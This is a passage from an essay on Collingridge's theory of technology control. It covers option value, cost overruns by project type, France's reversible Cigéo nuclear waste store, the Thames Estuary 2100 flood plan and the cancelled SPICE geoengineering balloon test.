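2. Suppose that each option turns out to be a mistake, and compare the monitoring cost (what it takes to find the mistake), the error cost, the control cost and the response time.
3. Where nobody can estimate the control cost, favour options with low fixed costs.
4. After choosing, keep looking for mistakes and be ready to reopen the decision.

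The options on the list depend heavily on who draws it up. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to identify the people a decision will affect, or how to give them influence over it. A council that consulted only architects and contractors in 1960 might have listed several kinds of tower but no houses.

Some of the figures can come from past decisions of the same kind. A planner who cannot predict how a new reactor will perform can still find out how the costs of earlier reactors compared with their budgets. Genus and Stirling think such knowledge may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody has yet operated the technology.

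### One large plant or six small units

Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,200 megawatts of new capacity. It can build a single plant of that size for £2.0 billion, all of which it must commit at the start. Or it can buy 200-megawatt units at £0.4 billion each and order them as demand grows. The small units cost 20% more per megawatt. Leaving out fuel and interest, the company would spend:

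| | Demand grows to 1,200 MW | Demand stalls at 400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| One large plant | £2.0 billion | £2.0 billion |
| Small units, ordered as needed | £2.4 billion | £0.8 billion |
| Effect of choosing small units | £0.4 billion more | £1.2 billion less |

If the chance of a stall is *p*, the small units save £1.2 billion × *p* on average and cost an extra £0.4 billion × (1 − *p*). The two amounts are equal when *p* is 25%. Above that, the small units are cheaper on average.

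The threshold rises to 33% if the company has to order so far ahead that a third unit is already under construction when demand stalls, because the saving then falls to £0.8 billion. Manufacturing experience could lower the threshold. If these were the first units of their kind and each doubling of output cut the cost of a unit by 10%, six would cost about £2.04 billion and the threshold would be about 3%.

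### Croy's objection

To decide whether the small units are worth the extra £0.4 billion, the company has to judge whether the chance of a stall is more than one in four. Collingridge held that people deciding under ignorance cannot make such judgements. Croy saw this as the basic weakness of Collingridge's case, because corrigibility costs money and people can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Knowing only that there will be mistakes isn't enough, since they may be trivial.

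Croy also argued that the costs in the procedure are hardest to estimate when people most need the estimates. In 1908 nobody expected cars to pollute the air on a large scale, so nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the pollution, let alone the cost of the damage. Even keeping options open requires a forecast. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is always practically infinite. People want to keep the useful options, so they have to predict which those will be.

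His last point was that flexibility can get in the way of an urgent goal. He said a less flexible approach may be at least as reasonable in cases such as the search for an AIDS cure and the race to the Moon, and the Apollo program supports his view.

Croy is right about error cost. Leaded petrol would have passed the comparison in 1925 because nobody had measured its worst harm, permanent injury to children. But he treats all the costs alike, and some are much easier to see than others. The electricity company can read in its contracts how much it would lose by stopping and how long a new unit takes to arrive, which gives it some idea of control cost and response time without a forecast of demand.

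The company can also judge whether the chance of a stall is above 25% without a very precise forecast of demand. Someone who knew how many reactors American utilities had cancelled, and how far British nuclear forecasts had overshot, could reasonably have put it above 25%. This judgement is still a forecast, but it concerns the reliability of forecasters rather than demand. So Collingridge's method does need some prediction, although he sometimes implied otherwise, but a crude prediction is enough.

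Planners now have a formal version of this method, reference class forecasting, in which they adjust a project's estimate using the overruns of similar past projects. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* describes it as the only existing method that allows for "unknown unknowns", because past overruns include the effects of problems that nobody foresaw. However, it requires similar past projects, and the motor car had none in 1908, so Croy's objection still largely holds for really new technologies.

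Thresholds can also mislead when they depend on a guess at how expensive a disaster would be, as in the argument for the fast breeder. The 25% in the power plant example depends instead on suppliers' prices, which the company can check.

Croy advised varying the approach according to how much people know. People who know nothing may as well choose at random or divide their money equally. People who know a little should develop several different options, some of them corrigible, and concentrate on fewer as they learn more. This advice is closer to Collingridge's than Croy's criticism suggests, because dividing money among several options and dropping the failures is a way of correcting mistakes cheaply. The practical difference is that Croy would let some of the options be inflexible.

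### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for people who can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. To apply them to the power plants, suppose that the electricity is worth £3.0 billion if demand grows and £1.0 billion if it stalls. After subtracting the cost of building, the company is left with:

| | Demand grows | Demand stalls | Worst result | Largest regret |
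|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large plant | £1.0 billion | −£1.0 billion | −£1.0 billion | £1.2 billion |
| Small units | £0.6 billion | £0.2 billion | £0.2 billion | £0.4 billion |

The maximin rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested minimising regret, the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Both rules favour the small units, as does treating growth and a stall as equally likely. An optimist who looks only at the best result would choose the large plant.

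These rules answer Croy only in part, because they depend on the list of outcomes, which is incomplete in a decision under ignorance. Suppose the maker of the small units might go out of business after delivering two, leaving the company to pay £1 billion in compensation for power it cannot supply. If demand then grows, the small units lose £0.8 billion, whereas the large plant would have earned £1.0 billion, a regret of £1.8 billion. If nobody thinks of the bankruptcy, both rules favour the small units. Once it is on the list, the regret rule favours the large plant, while maximin still favours the small units.

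Other analysts would use their best guesses as probabilities. Roy and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Grappling with Ignorance*, include such subjective probabilities among the tools of benefit-cost analysis, along with strategies made up of a series of decisions. A more recent school, "decision-making under deep uncertainty", is closer to Collingridge. Its practitioners typically test plans against many possible futures and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them. *Control in Crisis*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits them with making ignorance a prominent concern in climate and infrastructure planning.

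### The value of being able to stop

Economists had reached part of Collingridge's conclusion six years before *The Social Control of Technology*. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people would later learn more about its worth. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that if one choice is irreversible and useful information will arrive later, a person who compares only the average outcomes expected today will make the irreversible choice too often, because the comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on the information. Economists call this option value, though Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value".

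In the power plant example, a company that had to order all six small units at once would pay £2.4 billion whatever happened, and the large plant would always be cheaper. The small units are attractive only because the company can stop buying them. Stopping after two saves £1.6 billion, so if *p* is the chance of a stall, the freedom to stop is worth £1.6 billion × *p*. It costs £0.4 billion, so it breaks even when *p* is 25%.

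Croy complained that Collingridge never connected flexibility with making a technology's benefits exceed its costs. Option value makes that connection. The company cannot use it to find *p*, but some conclusions hold whatever *p* is. The ability to change course never has negative value, so if two options are otherwise equal, the flexible one is at least as good. But that ability is worth nothing to people who would not use it. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board gained little from being able to stop after each gas-cooled station, because it went on ordering them.

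The argument also applies to waiting. A natural area left undeveloped this year is still there next year, but in other cases inaction also does lasting damage, and option value can then favour acting early.

### Johnston's criticism and Collingridge's answer

Ron Johnston, a scholar of science policy, criticised Collingridge in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. Genus and Stirling group Johnston with critics who thought Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society, treating it as an outside force that people had to bring under control. Collingridge replied in the same journal in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find his reply somewhat defensive.

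This answer is fair for his case studies, which are full of ministries, manufacturers and experts with something to protect. It is less convincing for his claim that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself. The contrast between British and American reactor orders suggests that control cost also depends on who owns a technology, who pays for it and who would resist a change.

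In the power plant example, the manufacturer of the small units might insist on a contract for at least four. If demand stalled, the company would then spend £1.6 billion instead of £0.8 billion, and the threshold would rise from 25% to 50%. The units would still be small, but the company would lose much of the flexibility it was paying for. Anyone using the procedure should therefore include contracts, promised jobs and political commitments when estimating the control cost. Even an accurate estimate won't deter a government that, as Brian Martin suspected, wants a project partly because it will be hard to stop.

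### Familiar and unfamiliar hazards

How well people can estimate the error cost depends on the kind of hazard. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson compares what people know about a risk with their ability to control it, and finds three kinds of risk that industrial countries have managed fairly well and three that have given them more trouble:

| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Ability to control | Examples |
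|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed fairly well* | | | |
| New technology with a familiar hazard | Good | Good, though often late | Pollutants from burning fuel |
| Complex systems with precautions built in | Limited | Strong | Reactors, airliners |
| Extreme risks from scientific research | Very weak | Very strong | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders |
| *More difficult* | | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Weak at first | Often contested | CFCs and the ozone layer |
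| Harm that depends on people's reactions | Weak | Hard to enforce | Smartphones and road safety |
| Loosely defined technologies | Weak | Hard to target | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence |

Parson concludes that a newly discovered way of causing harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology. CFC gases were already in wide use when chemists worked out in the 1970s that they damage the ozone layer. Scientists needed time to agree about the discovery, and manufacturers had a reason to prolong the argument. Parson also includes substances that people knew were dangerous but thought harmless in small amounts, so leaded petrol is another example.

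This limits what the procedure can do. People can estimate the error cost of a familiar hazard, but ordinary risk analysis would often have been enough for that. When the hazard is unfamiliar, they have only the control cost and response time to go on. These can at least give them a reason not to adopt something on a large scale before they know how they would get rid of it.

Parson is cautious about the successes. Regulators who control pollution late have succeeded only if nature has not suffered sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime. Physicists went ahead with new particle colliders after checking whether collisions could start a runaway process that would destroy the Earth. No such process started, but that doesn't show whether their assessment was sound or they were lucky.

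Trial and error is also not always a sensible way to learn. STEPS Centre's *When ignorance does more than you think* describes how operators of critical infrastructure avoid experimenting on it, because the first error might leave no chance for another trial. Collingridge's advice applies better to building infrastructure than to operating it. For example, a grid company can add lines in stages and still forbid its operators to experiment on a live network.

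For risks that people do not yet understand, Parson suggests regulating earlier and more broadly, with rules that officials can tighten or relax as they learn. His example is gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people own them, regulators have few ways to control their use, so they must either act earlier or hope that no harm results. His suggestion makes the regulation corrigible even if the technology may not be. But it also gives more power to technical bodies, which Parson acknowledges raises questions about accountability and democratic legitimacy. Collingridge had studied Kehoe's influence over the science of lead, and would probably have asked who would fund criticism of those bodies.

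### Cost overruns by type of project

Larger collections of projects offer a better test than Collingridge's chosen failures of whether big, indivisible ones really are harder to keep under control. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final cost of 11,011 projects in 126 countries with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. Their 23 project types include:

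| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Computer systems (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
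| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues attribute the pattern to modularity, which means building a project from many copies of a standard part. A solar farm is made of panels, which are made of cells. Builders improve with repetition, and a fault in one panel stays in that panel. Flyvbjerg's reasoning is close to Collingridge's. In Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, he says that people are bad at getting things right the first time and that their way of learning "is designed for trial and error".

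The statistical test of this explanation is weak. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had no measure of modularity, so they classed the four types with the smallest overruns as modular and compared them with the rest. The modular group overran by 12% on average and the others by 54%, but choosing the groups this way guaranteed that the modular one would do better. Flyvbjerg had already argued for modularity in *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), but he and his colleagues chose the dividing line after seeing the overruns. It separates pipelines from roads, although their overruns are almost the same.

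Computer systems also distort the comparison, because they make up more than half of the "other" group. Without them, the group's average overrun falls from 54% to about 33%. The researchers also report that extreme overruns are so common in this group that its average never settles, however many projects they add. But *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, another paper from Flyvbjerg's team, found that computer systems were the only one of the 23 types with overruns that extreme. The unstable average therefore probably reflects computer systems more than large construction projects. Software is also easier to change than concrete, so a large overrun isn't a sign that a technology is inflexible.

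The evidence for a gap between nuclear and solar power is stronger. In 2025 a Boston University team led by Benjamin Sovacool published a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Boston University reports that the nuclear plants in the study cost on average 102.5% more than planned. The average overrun was 36.7% for hydroelectric projects and 5.2% for wind, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). The average overstates the typical nuclear overrun because a few plants went far over budget. For pressurised water reactors, the most common type, the National Infrastructure Commission's annex gives an average overrun of 95% but a median of 47%.

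The Boston figures also suggest that larger projects overrun by more. According to Power Magazine, the average project overran by 40.6%, but the projects together cost $1,358 billion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of 67%. Projects with bigger budgets must therefore have had bigger percentage overruns. Day, reporting on the study for Air Quality News, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the risk was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts.

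Comparing different types of project, such as reactors and solar farms, cannot separate the effect of size from that of their other differences. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, came closer to isolating size by comparing projects of the same type, in a sample of 350 electricity projects. Larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants tended to have worse overruns, while larger wind and solar farms tended to have smaller ones. A large solar farm is still made of small panels, so unit size rather than project size seems to matter. This supports Collingridge's choice of unit size as a warning sign. However, Wilson and colleagues drew on earlier overrun data from Sovacool's group, so the evidence is less independent than it looks.

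An overrun measures how wrong the builders' estimate was, not what it would cost to abandon the project or whether the project was worth building at its final price. But overruns affect the choice between large and small projects. In the power plant example, a 20% overrun would raise the large plant's cost to £2.4 billion. Small units built on budget would then be no more expensive than the large plant, even if demand grew as forecast.

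### Whether small steps are too slow for climate change

Genus and Stirling also worry that climate change requires rapid change across whole economies, while Collingridge recommended small steps. They reply that small steps can add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains. Delay does lasting harm because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A government that puts off a large low-carbon project can still decide not to build it, but it loses the chance to prevent emissions in the meantime.

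Wilson and colleagues offer evidence that small units can be the faster choice. They compared energy technologies, from household appliances to power stations, by unit size or cost, and found that cheaper units tended to take less time to go from 1% to 50% of their market. Smaller units also had higher learning rates. The IPCC, the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, published a similar result for 41 technologies, based on *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* by Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020).

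In Wilson and colleagues' data, unit cost accounts for only 22% of the variation in how fast technologies spread, and unit size for about a third of the variation in learning rates. Unit cost accounts for 80% of the variation in how long a technology lasts, and cheaper units wear out sooner. Short lifetimes create waste, but they also make mistakes easier to correct, as the turnover of cars did with leaded petrol.

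Cars and the French reactor programme are important exceptions. Cars are fairly small units, but they spread slowly because they needed roads and changed the way people lived. The French programme was fast despite its large units. Wilson and colleagues tested each relationship separately and did not control for influences such as profitability. One of them, Arnulf Grubler, was also a party to the dispute about whether reactors get more expensive with experience.

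Solar power is the best example of small steps adding up quickly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite figures showing that renewable sources overtook coal in world electricity production for the first time in the first half of 2025. They attribute a 90% fall in the price of solar panels over the past decade to a learning rate of 20%, with output doubling about every three years. But those rates would only about halve the price, so something else must have helped. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that larger factories explain over a third of the fall in cost between 2001 and 2012. Households can buy panels a few at a time only because someone has already built an enormous factory, which is less flexible than the panels it makes.

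Small units also depend on large systems. Electric cars need charging stations, and millions of solar panels and heat pumps need a stronger grid. Some of this infrastructure can grow in stages, but a national hydrogen network or a long-distance power line needs heavy spending before it is useful. Standard parts also make change harder, since a country that has settled on one railway gauge finds it very hard to switch to another.

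Some purposes have no small-scale option, and Wilson and colleagues name steel, cement and long-distance flights as examples. A government that wants to cut these emissions may have to commit itself to large projects before it knows how well they will work, and hurrying may make them go worse. *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems* reports that experienced practitioners expected accelerated schedules and time-limited subsidies to lead to less accurate estimates, more delays and some outright failures. Building one plant first would let engineers look for its faults before they copied it, but the existing plants would go on emitting in the meantime.

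## Reversible decisions in practice: nuclear waste, flood defence and research funding

Since Collingridge wrote, governments and research funders have adopted several policies that resemble his advice. He may not have influenced them, since people kept their options open long before 1980 and planners can reach the same idea through economics, engineering or ordinary caution. France has written reversibility into law and London's flood planners have built it into their timetable, both apparently without drawing on Collingridge. The research-policy movement that does cite him, responsible innovation, has made little use of his advice beyond the dilemma.

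### What French law means by "reversible"

France plans to bury its most radioactive waste about 500 metres underground, in a layer of clay near the village of Bure in the east of the country. The store, Cigéo, would hold 83,000 cubic metres. About 10,000 of these are high-level waste, which is what remains of used reactor fuel after reprocessing, and the rest is long-lived intermediate-level waste. Amblard and Salmon (2026), in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, an evaluation for the French parliament, report that the two kinds make up 3% of the volume of the country's radioactive waste and hold 99% of its radioactivity. (Amblard, a member of parliament, is on leave from the reactor builder Framatome.)

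A 1991 law had kept three options under study: burial, long-term storage at or near the surface, and transmutation, which would turn long-lived atoms into shorter-lived ones. Fifteen years later Parliament chose burial, but required that it be reversible for at least 100 years. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the aim was to leave choices to later generations, including whether to remove the waste.

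Parliament defined the word in 2016. Under the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d’une installation de stockage* (2016), reversibility is the ability of successive generations either to go on building and operating the store or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The law attaches several duties to this definition:

- Andra, the national waste agency, must build the store in stages, with a design that it can adapt and a flexible way of operating it.
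- The store must open with a pilot phase, in which every package stays easy to retrieve and workers practise retrieving some of them.
- Reviews of reversibility must take place at least every five years. The original bill had said ten, and the Senate halved the interval.
- The government's authorisation must set a minimum period of reversibility, which cannot be less than 100 years.
- Only a new law can close the store for good.

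The 2016 law also removed a safeguard. Until then, the government could not authorise the store until Parliament had passed a law on it. Parliament now has its say after the pilot phase, when the ramp, the first tunnels and the surface buildings will already exist. The expected timetable is:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2027 at the earliest | The government authorises the store |
| About 2050 | The store opens for its pilot phase |
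| About 2060 | Parliament reviews the pilot phase and votes on how reversibility should work from then on |
| About 2080 | The first high-level waste goes underground |
| About 2150 | Parliament decides whether to close the store |

Cigéo is a mixed case by Collingridge's four signs. Its lead time is extremely long, and a ramp into the clay has no other use. But an executive at Orano, the company that reprocesses French fuel, puts the first stage of construction at €9.7 billion, about a quarter of the total cost. Andra would dig the remaining tunnels over the following century, so a later government could stop the project and save most of the money, unlike the owner of a finished reactor.

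### Getting the waste back out

Remote-controlled machines would retrieve the waste. High-level waste would lie in narrow horizontal tubes more than 100 metres long, and intermediate-level waste in larger tunnels. The clay slowly squeezes the tubes and tunnels, so they must be strong enough to keep their shape for over a century. Every package needs enough space around it for a machine to grip it, and must still hold its contents when the machine pulls. The outsides of the packages will corrode, which would make them harder to move. In March 2026 a parliamentary delegation heard that robots could clean off the corrosion first. France's nuclear safety authority, the ASNR, still wants better answers about the corrosion of metal parts in the high-level tubes before it lets the store open.

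Andra would also close the store in stages, each of which would make retrieving packages more laborious, expensive and dangerous. *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire*, published by the campaign site Bure en Retz, reproduces a passage in which a parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety concluded that reversibility seemed possible only during the first decades of operation. France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental groups, told the same inquiry that nobody would ever be able to recover the packages. Andra disagrees, and the trials in the pilot phase should show who is right, at least for packages underground for only a few years.

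France's StocaMine, an underground store in an old potash mine in Alsace, was described as reversible but turned out not to be. It began taking toxic industrial waste in 1999 and stopped after a fire in 2002. According to Amblard and Salmon, its operators could not guarantee to retrieve the waste because they had no reliable record of where everything was, the containers had decayed, and the salt was slowly closing the tunnels. Some of those involved had also encouraged the public to think that the storage was temporary. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost rose every year while the official promise of reversibility stayed the same. The five-yearly reviews at Cigéo could detect such a change if the reviewers test the equipment as well as checking that the promise is still in force.

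The people checking Cigéo have better resources than the critics of leaded petrol had. A local committee at Bure used its small budget to hire a German specialist, Matthias Niemeyer, to examine Andra's forecasts of what would happen if someone drilled into the forgotten store centuries from now. He sent Andra 179 questions and was eventually satisfied with the answers to all but four. He found that Andra had ignored the radioactive dust a drilling crew would breathe in, and that some of its factors for converting radioactivity in the environment into human exposure differed eightfold from those used in Germany and Switzerland. Niemeyer considered these points secondary to the overall case for safety. Even so, this is close to the arrangement Collingridge wanted, in which someone outside the responsible agency has the money to look for its mistakes.

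### What reversibility costs

The government put the full cost of Cigéo at €37 billion in 2026, according to Amblard and Salmon. Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026), a digest of press reports, gives the official figure as €33.36 billion. In 2016 the energy minister set a target of €25 billion, while Andra's own estimate was €34.5 billion, according to a record of hearings at the Assemblée nationale. The Orano executive says the cost has risen by only 15% since the first estimates, after adjusting for inflation.

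Amblard and Salmon give no separate figure for the cost of reversibility. It would be hard to calculate, because strong packages and tunnels also make the store safer to operate. But France's audit office calculated in 2012 that if Cigéo's estimated cost doubled, nuclear electricity would cost about 1% more to produce. Even if reversibility accounted for a fifth of the store's cost, it would therefore add only about 0.2% to the cost of the electricity, which is a small price in financial terms for keeping the decision reversible.

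### The burden of an open store

The more serious objection is that an open store depends on people to keep it safe. They have to ventilate the tunnels, watch for fires, and repair the machinery until the store is closed, when the clay is supposed to contain the waste without help. France's former radiation safety institute, the IRSN, argued against long-term storage at the surface because nobody can guarantee that society will always look after it. The institute thought it wrong to impose this burden on later generations when a lasting solution was available. The same reasoning counts against leaving an underground store open for longer than necessary.

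Some of the waste is more dangerous while the store is open. About 18% of the planned volume is set in bitumen, which burns. Andra expects no danger of fire after closure, because there will be no oxygen, but an open store has plenty. Other packages give off hydrogen, so Andra plans to ventilate their tunnels to prevent an explosion. If a war or an economic collapse drove the staff away, the waste would be underground without ventilation or seals. Andra has agreed to study what would happen if people abandoned the store during its working life. Retrieval is also dangerous, since workers can drop or damage packages and receive a dose of radiation. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the commission that evaluates French research on nuclear waste, told Parliament that because of these dangers, any decision to retrieve packages would need a justification.

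Nuclear waste is a difficult case for Collingridge's method, because correcting one kind of mistake makes another more likely. An open store lets later generations retrieve the waste if the geologists are wrong or someone invents a better treatment, but it endangers them if they are poor, careless or at war, when a closed store would protect them. His formula for the total cost of an error doesn't settle which mistake to fear more, and the waste will outlast any institution that might monitor it.

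But the conflict is smaller in practice than in principle. High-level waste needs decades to cool before burial, and Andra expects to take about a century to fill the store, so much of it would have to stay open for most of the 100 years regardless of the law. The extra burden comes mainly from leaving full sections unsealed, or from later parliaments postponing the final closure. Keeping the waste at the surface would be easier to reverse than either, but it would need guards and repairs for as long as the waste was dangerous. France's compromise of closing the store in steps, with a decision before each, seems reasonable if the reviews can also lead to sealing.

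Andra applied for authorisation in January 2023, and the safety authority gave a favourable opinion in November 2025. A public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026. The government had brought it forward from the autumn, so it opened a month before Amblard and Salmon published their evaluation. nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026) reports that the inquiry drew 3,166 contributions and led to a favourable opinion in August. The two reservations concerned parliamentary oversight and reversibility. According to Yaktu, the inquiry commission wants Parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reversibility reviews. The government has yet to decide on the authorisation. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires : avis favorable de la commission d'enquête pour Cigéo* (2026) describes the inquiry as an essential step towards it.

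Amblard and Salmon would like another parliamentary evaluation in about 2040, before any waste arrives. Their history of the idea of reversibility includes the laws, the public debate of 2013 and an international conference of 2010 that linked reversibility to ethics and precaution. It does not mention Collingridge, and there seems to be no evidence elsewhere that he influenced the idea.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

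The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from tidal floods since the early 1980s. It will eventually need to be upgraded or replaced as the sea rises, but nobody knows how fast that will happen. The traditional approach would be to choose a sea-level forecast for 2100 and build for it. If the forecast proved too high, London would have paid for a barrier it did not need, and if too low, the new barrier would be too small.

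The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a different kind of plan in 2012. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan sets out several sequences of work, which it calls pathways. Climate London (2021), in teaching notes on the plan, explains that all of these begin with the same work and separate only at later decision points. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options for the end of the century:

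1. Improve the existing barrier.
2. Improve it and set aside land to store flood water.
3. Build a new barrier.
4. Build a barrier with locks, so that ships can still pass when it has to close often.

The plan ties some of the work to the height of the water. For example, it calls for higher defences downstream of the barrier once an extreme water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference height. In the first stage, engineers would raise the defences by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place. The extreme level is the one with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. Statisticians have to estimate it from tide records and models because a gauge cannot measure it directly. Their estimate is still a prediction, but a much easier one than forecasting the climate of 2100.

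A trigger is useful only if there is time to act on it. Suppose that London will need a new barrier when the sea has risen another 40 centimetres, and that a barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 50 years, so the government has 20 years to decide. If it rises a quarter faster, at 10 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 40 years, and the time to decide is halved to 10 years. Planners need to keep measuring the rise and to know how long they need to respond.

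According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks every five years indicators such as the condition of the defences and the number of people and buildings behind them. It also tracks changes in the rate of sea-level rise, and it reviews the whole plan every ten years. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), which presents the findings of its ten-year monitoring review, reports that 1.42 million people benefit from the plan, in an area with 586,000 homes. The agency used the report's new projections of sea level, river flow and population in its review of the plan.

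The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the review changed:

| | Plan of 2012 | Plan after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose an option for the end of the century | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Options for replacing the barrier | All open | All open |

When it announced the new plan, the Environment Agency attributed the earlier dates to accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. With higher walls upstream, the barrier could stay open during smaller tidal surges, leaving more time for maintenance.

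This is the kind of monitoring Collingridge called for. The planners looked for signs that they were wrong, found some, and corrected the timetable more than twenty-five years before the first deadline, without having to demolish anything they had built. The correction was easy partly because so far it had changed only the plan. Councils and landowners must now rebuild the riverside walls fifteen years earlier than planned, and the plan's success depends on whether they do.

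The plan also does not make the barrier itself any more flexible. A tidal barrier has to be built whole, takes decades to plan and build, and incurs most of its cost before it stops any floods. The Environment Agency has put off choosing one until it knows more, and this delay has the option value that Arrow and Fisher described. Waiting also has a drawback, because keeping all four options open means stopping developers from building houses on land that might store flood water or hold the end of a new barrier. Such houses would entrench the old barrier even if nobody had decided to keep it.

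There seems to be no evidence that the planners took their approach from Collingridge. Their approach belongs to the school of decision-making under deep uncertainty, which reached many of his conclusions through climate modelling and engineering. The Thames plan probably comes closest to his method of all the cases in this history, because it includes a way to detect a mistake, a remedy, and an estimate of how long the remedy takes.

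### The SPICE balloon

In September 2011, British university scientists announced plans to float a tethered balloon a kilometre above the ground and pump water up to it through a hose. The water would come out as a mist and evaporate before it landed. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* gives the pumping rate as 100 kilograms an hour. The whole test would have used a few dozen litres, and nobody involved thought it dangerous.

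The test was part of a £1.6 million project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Its researchers wanted to know whether people could cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. A working system might need a pipe 20 kilometres long, and the balloon test would have shown how wind affects a shorter one. The scientists described the test as Britain's first field test of a geoengineering technology, one designed to change the climate deliberately on a large scale.

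The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, had put the test behind a stage gate, a checkpoint that a project must pass before it can start its next phase. Companies had long used stage gates in developing products. According to slides published by the National Academies, the researchers had to show that the test was safe and legal, and that they had explained its purpose clearly. They also had to describe possible future uses and their effects, arrange to review these as new information emerged, and have a way of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought. The project passed on safety and legality, but the reviewers wanted more work on its explanation and its account of future uses before they would give full approval.

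The funder postponed the test, and more than 50 campaigning organisations signed a letter demanding that it stop the project. The test still had not cleared the gate when the team called it off in May 2012. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, told Physics World (*Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*) that the council had taken a very long time and "we've had enough of waiting". Cressey reports in *Canceled* that an earlier patent application for some of the technology had also raised questions, and that the researchers complained that geoengineering research had no agreed rules. In a statement collected by the Science Media Centre, one scientist said that the failure to clear the gate justified postponing the test, but that the laboratory and desk research should continue.

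As a way of managing research, the stage gate had several qualities that Collingridge wanted. The funder committed money in steps and could stop one part of the project without losing the rest. It also asked the researchers to keep looking for unexpected effects, which ordinary safety rules would not have required.

Collingridge might not have stopped the SPICE balloon test, which was about as corrigible as an experiment can be, since the researchers could have ended it by turning off a pump. Critics had some reason to worry about what it might lead to. If countries used particles to hold down the temperature for decades and then stopped, the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two and the warming they had masked would return quickly. The control cost of such a system could therefore be enormous. Almost all the participants in public workshops on SPICE were willing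 to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with the technology it was for.

Opponents could reply that entrenchment begins with small things, such as a patent, a research group and a firm that hopes for contracts. Collingridge's work on the commitments of experts gives this some support. But a patent can be dealt with separately, for example by requiring the owner to disclose it or give it up, and a few dozen litres of water would not have committed anyone to a 20-kilometre pipe. On his criteria, the case for allowing the test looks stronger. Stopping cheap experiments can also leave a later government to choose under pressure, knowing less than it might have.

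### What responsible innovation took from him

SPICE became a standard example for responsible innovation. In a 2013 article, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described the project and set out four duties for researchers and funders: to anticipate possible effects, reflect on their own assumptions, include outsiders in the discussion, and respond by changing course. The research council adopted a version of this framework, and the European Union made responsible innovation a theme of its Horizon 2020 research programme.

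The evidence of Collingridge's influence is clear here. Stilgoe and his colleagues cite his dilemma, and Genus and Stirling list nine other works from the movement that do so. Genus and Stirling also see his idea of corrigibility behind the duty to respond, which Stilgoe and his colleagues define partly as the capacity to change direction when circumstances change. His influence on the SPICE decision itself is harder to trace, because the stage gate came from product development and the review took place two years before Stilgoe and his colleagues published their article.

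Genus and Stirling complain that most of these writers stop at the dilemma. They name only three works that discuss corrigibility in any detail, and find that the movement has neglected the hedging circle, the dogmatism of experts, the narrowing effect of competition and the drawbacks of large scale. They didn't count how many publications leave these out, so the finding rests on their reading of the literature. They are also advocates who want responsible innovation to pay more attention to power and democratic accountability, but their examples are convincing.

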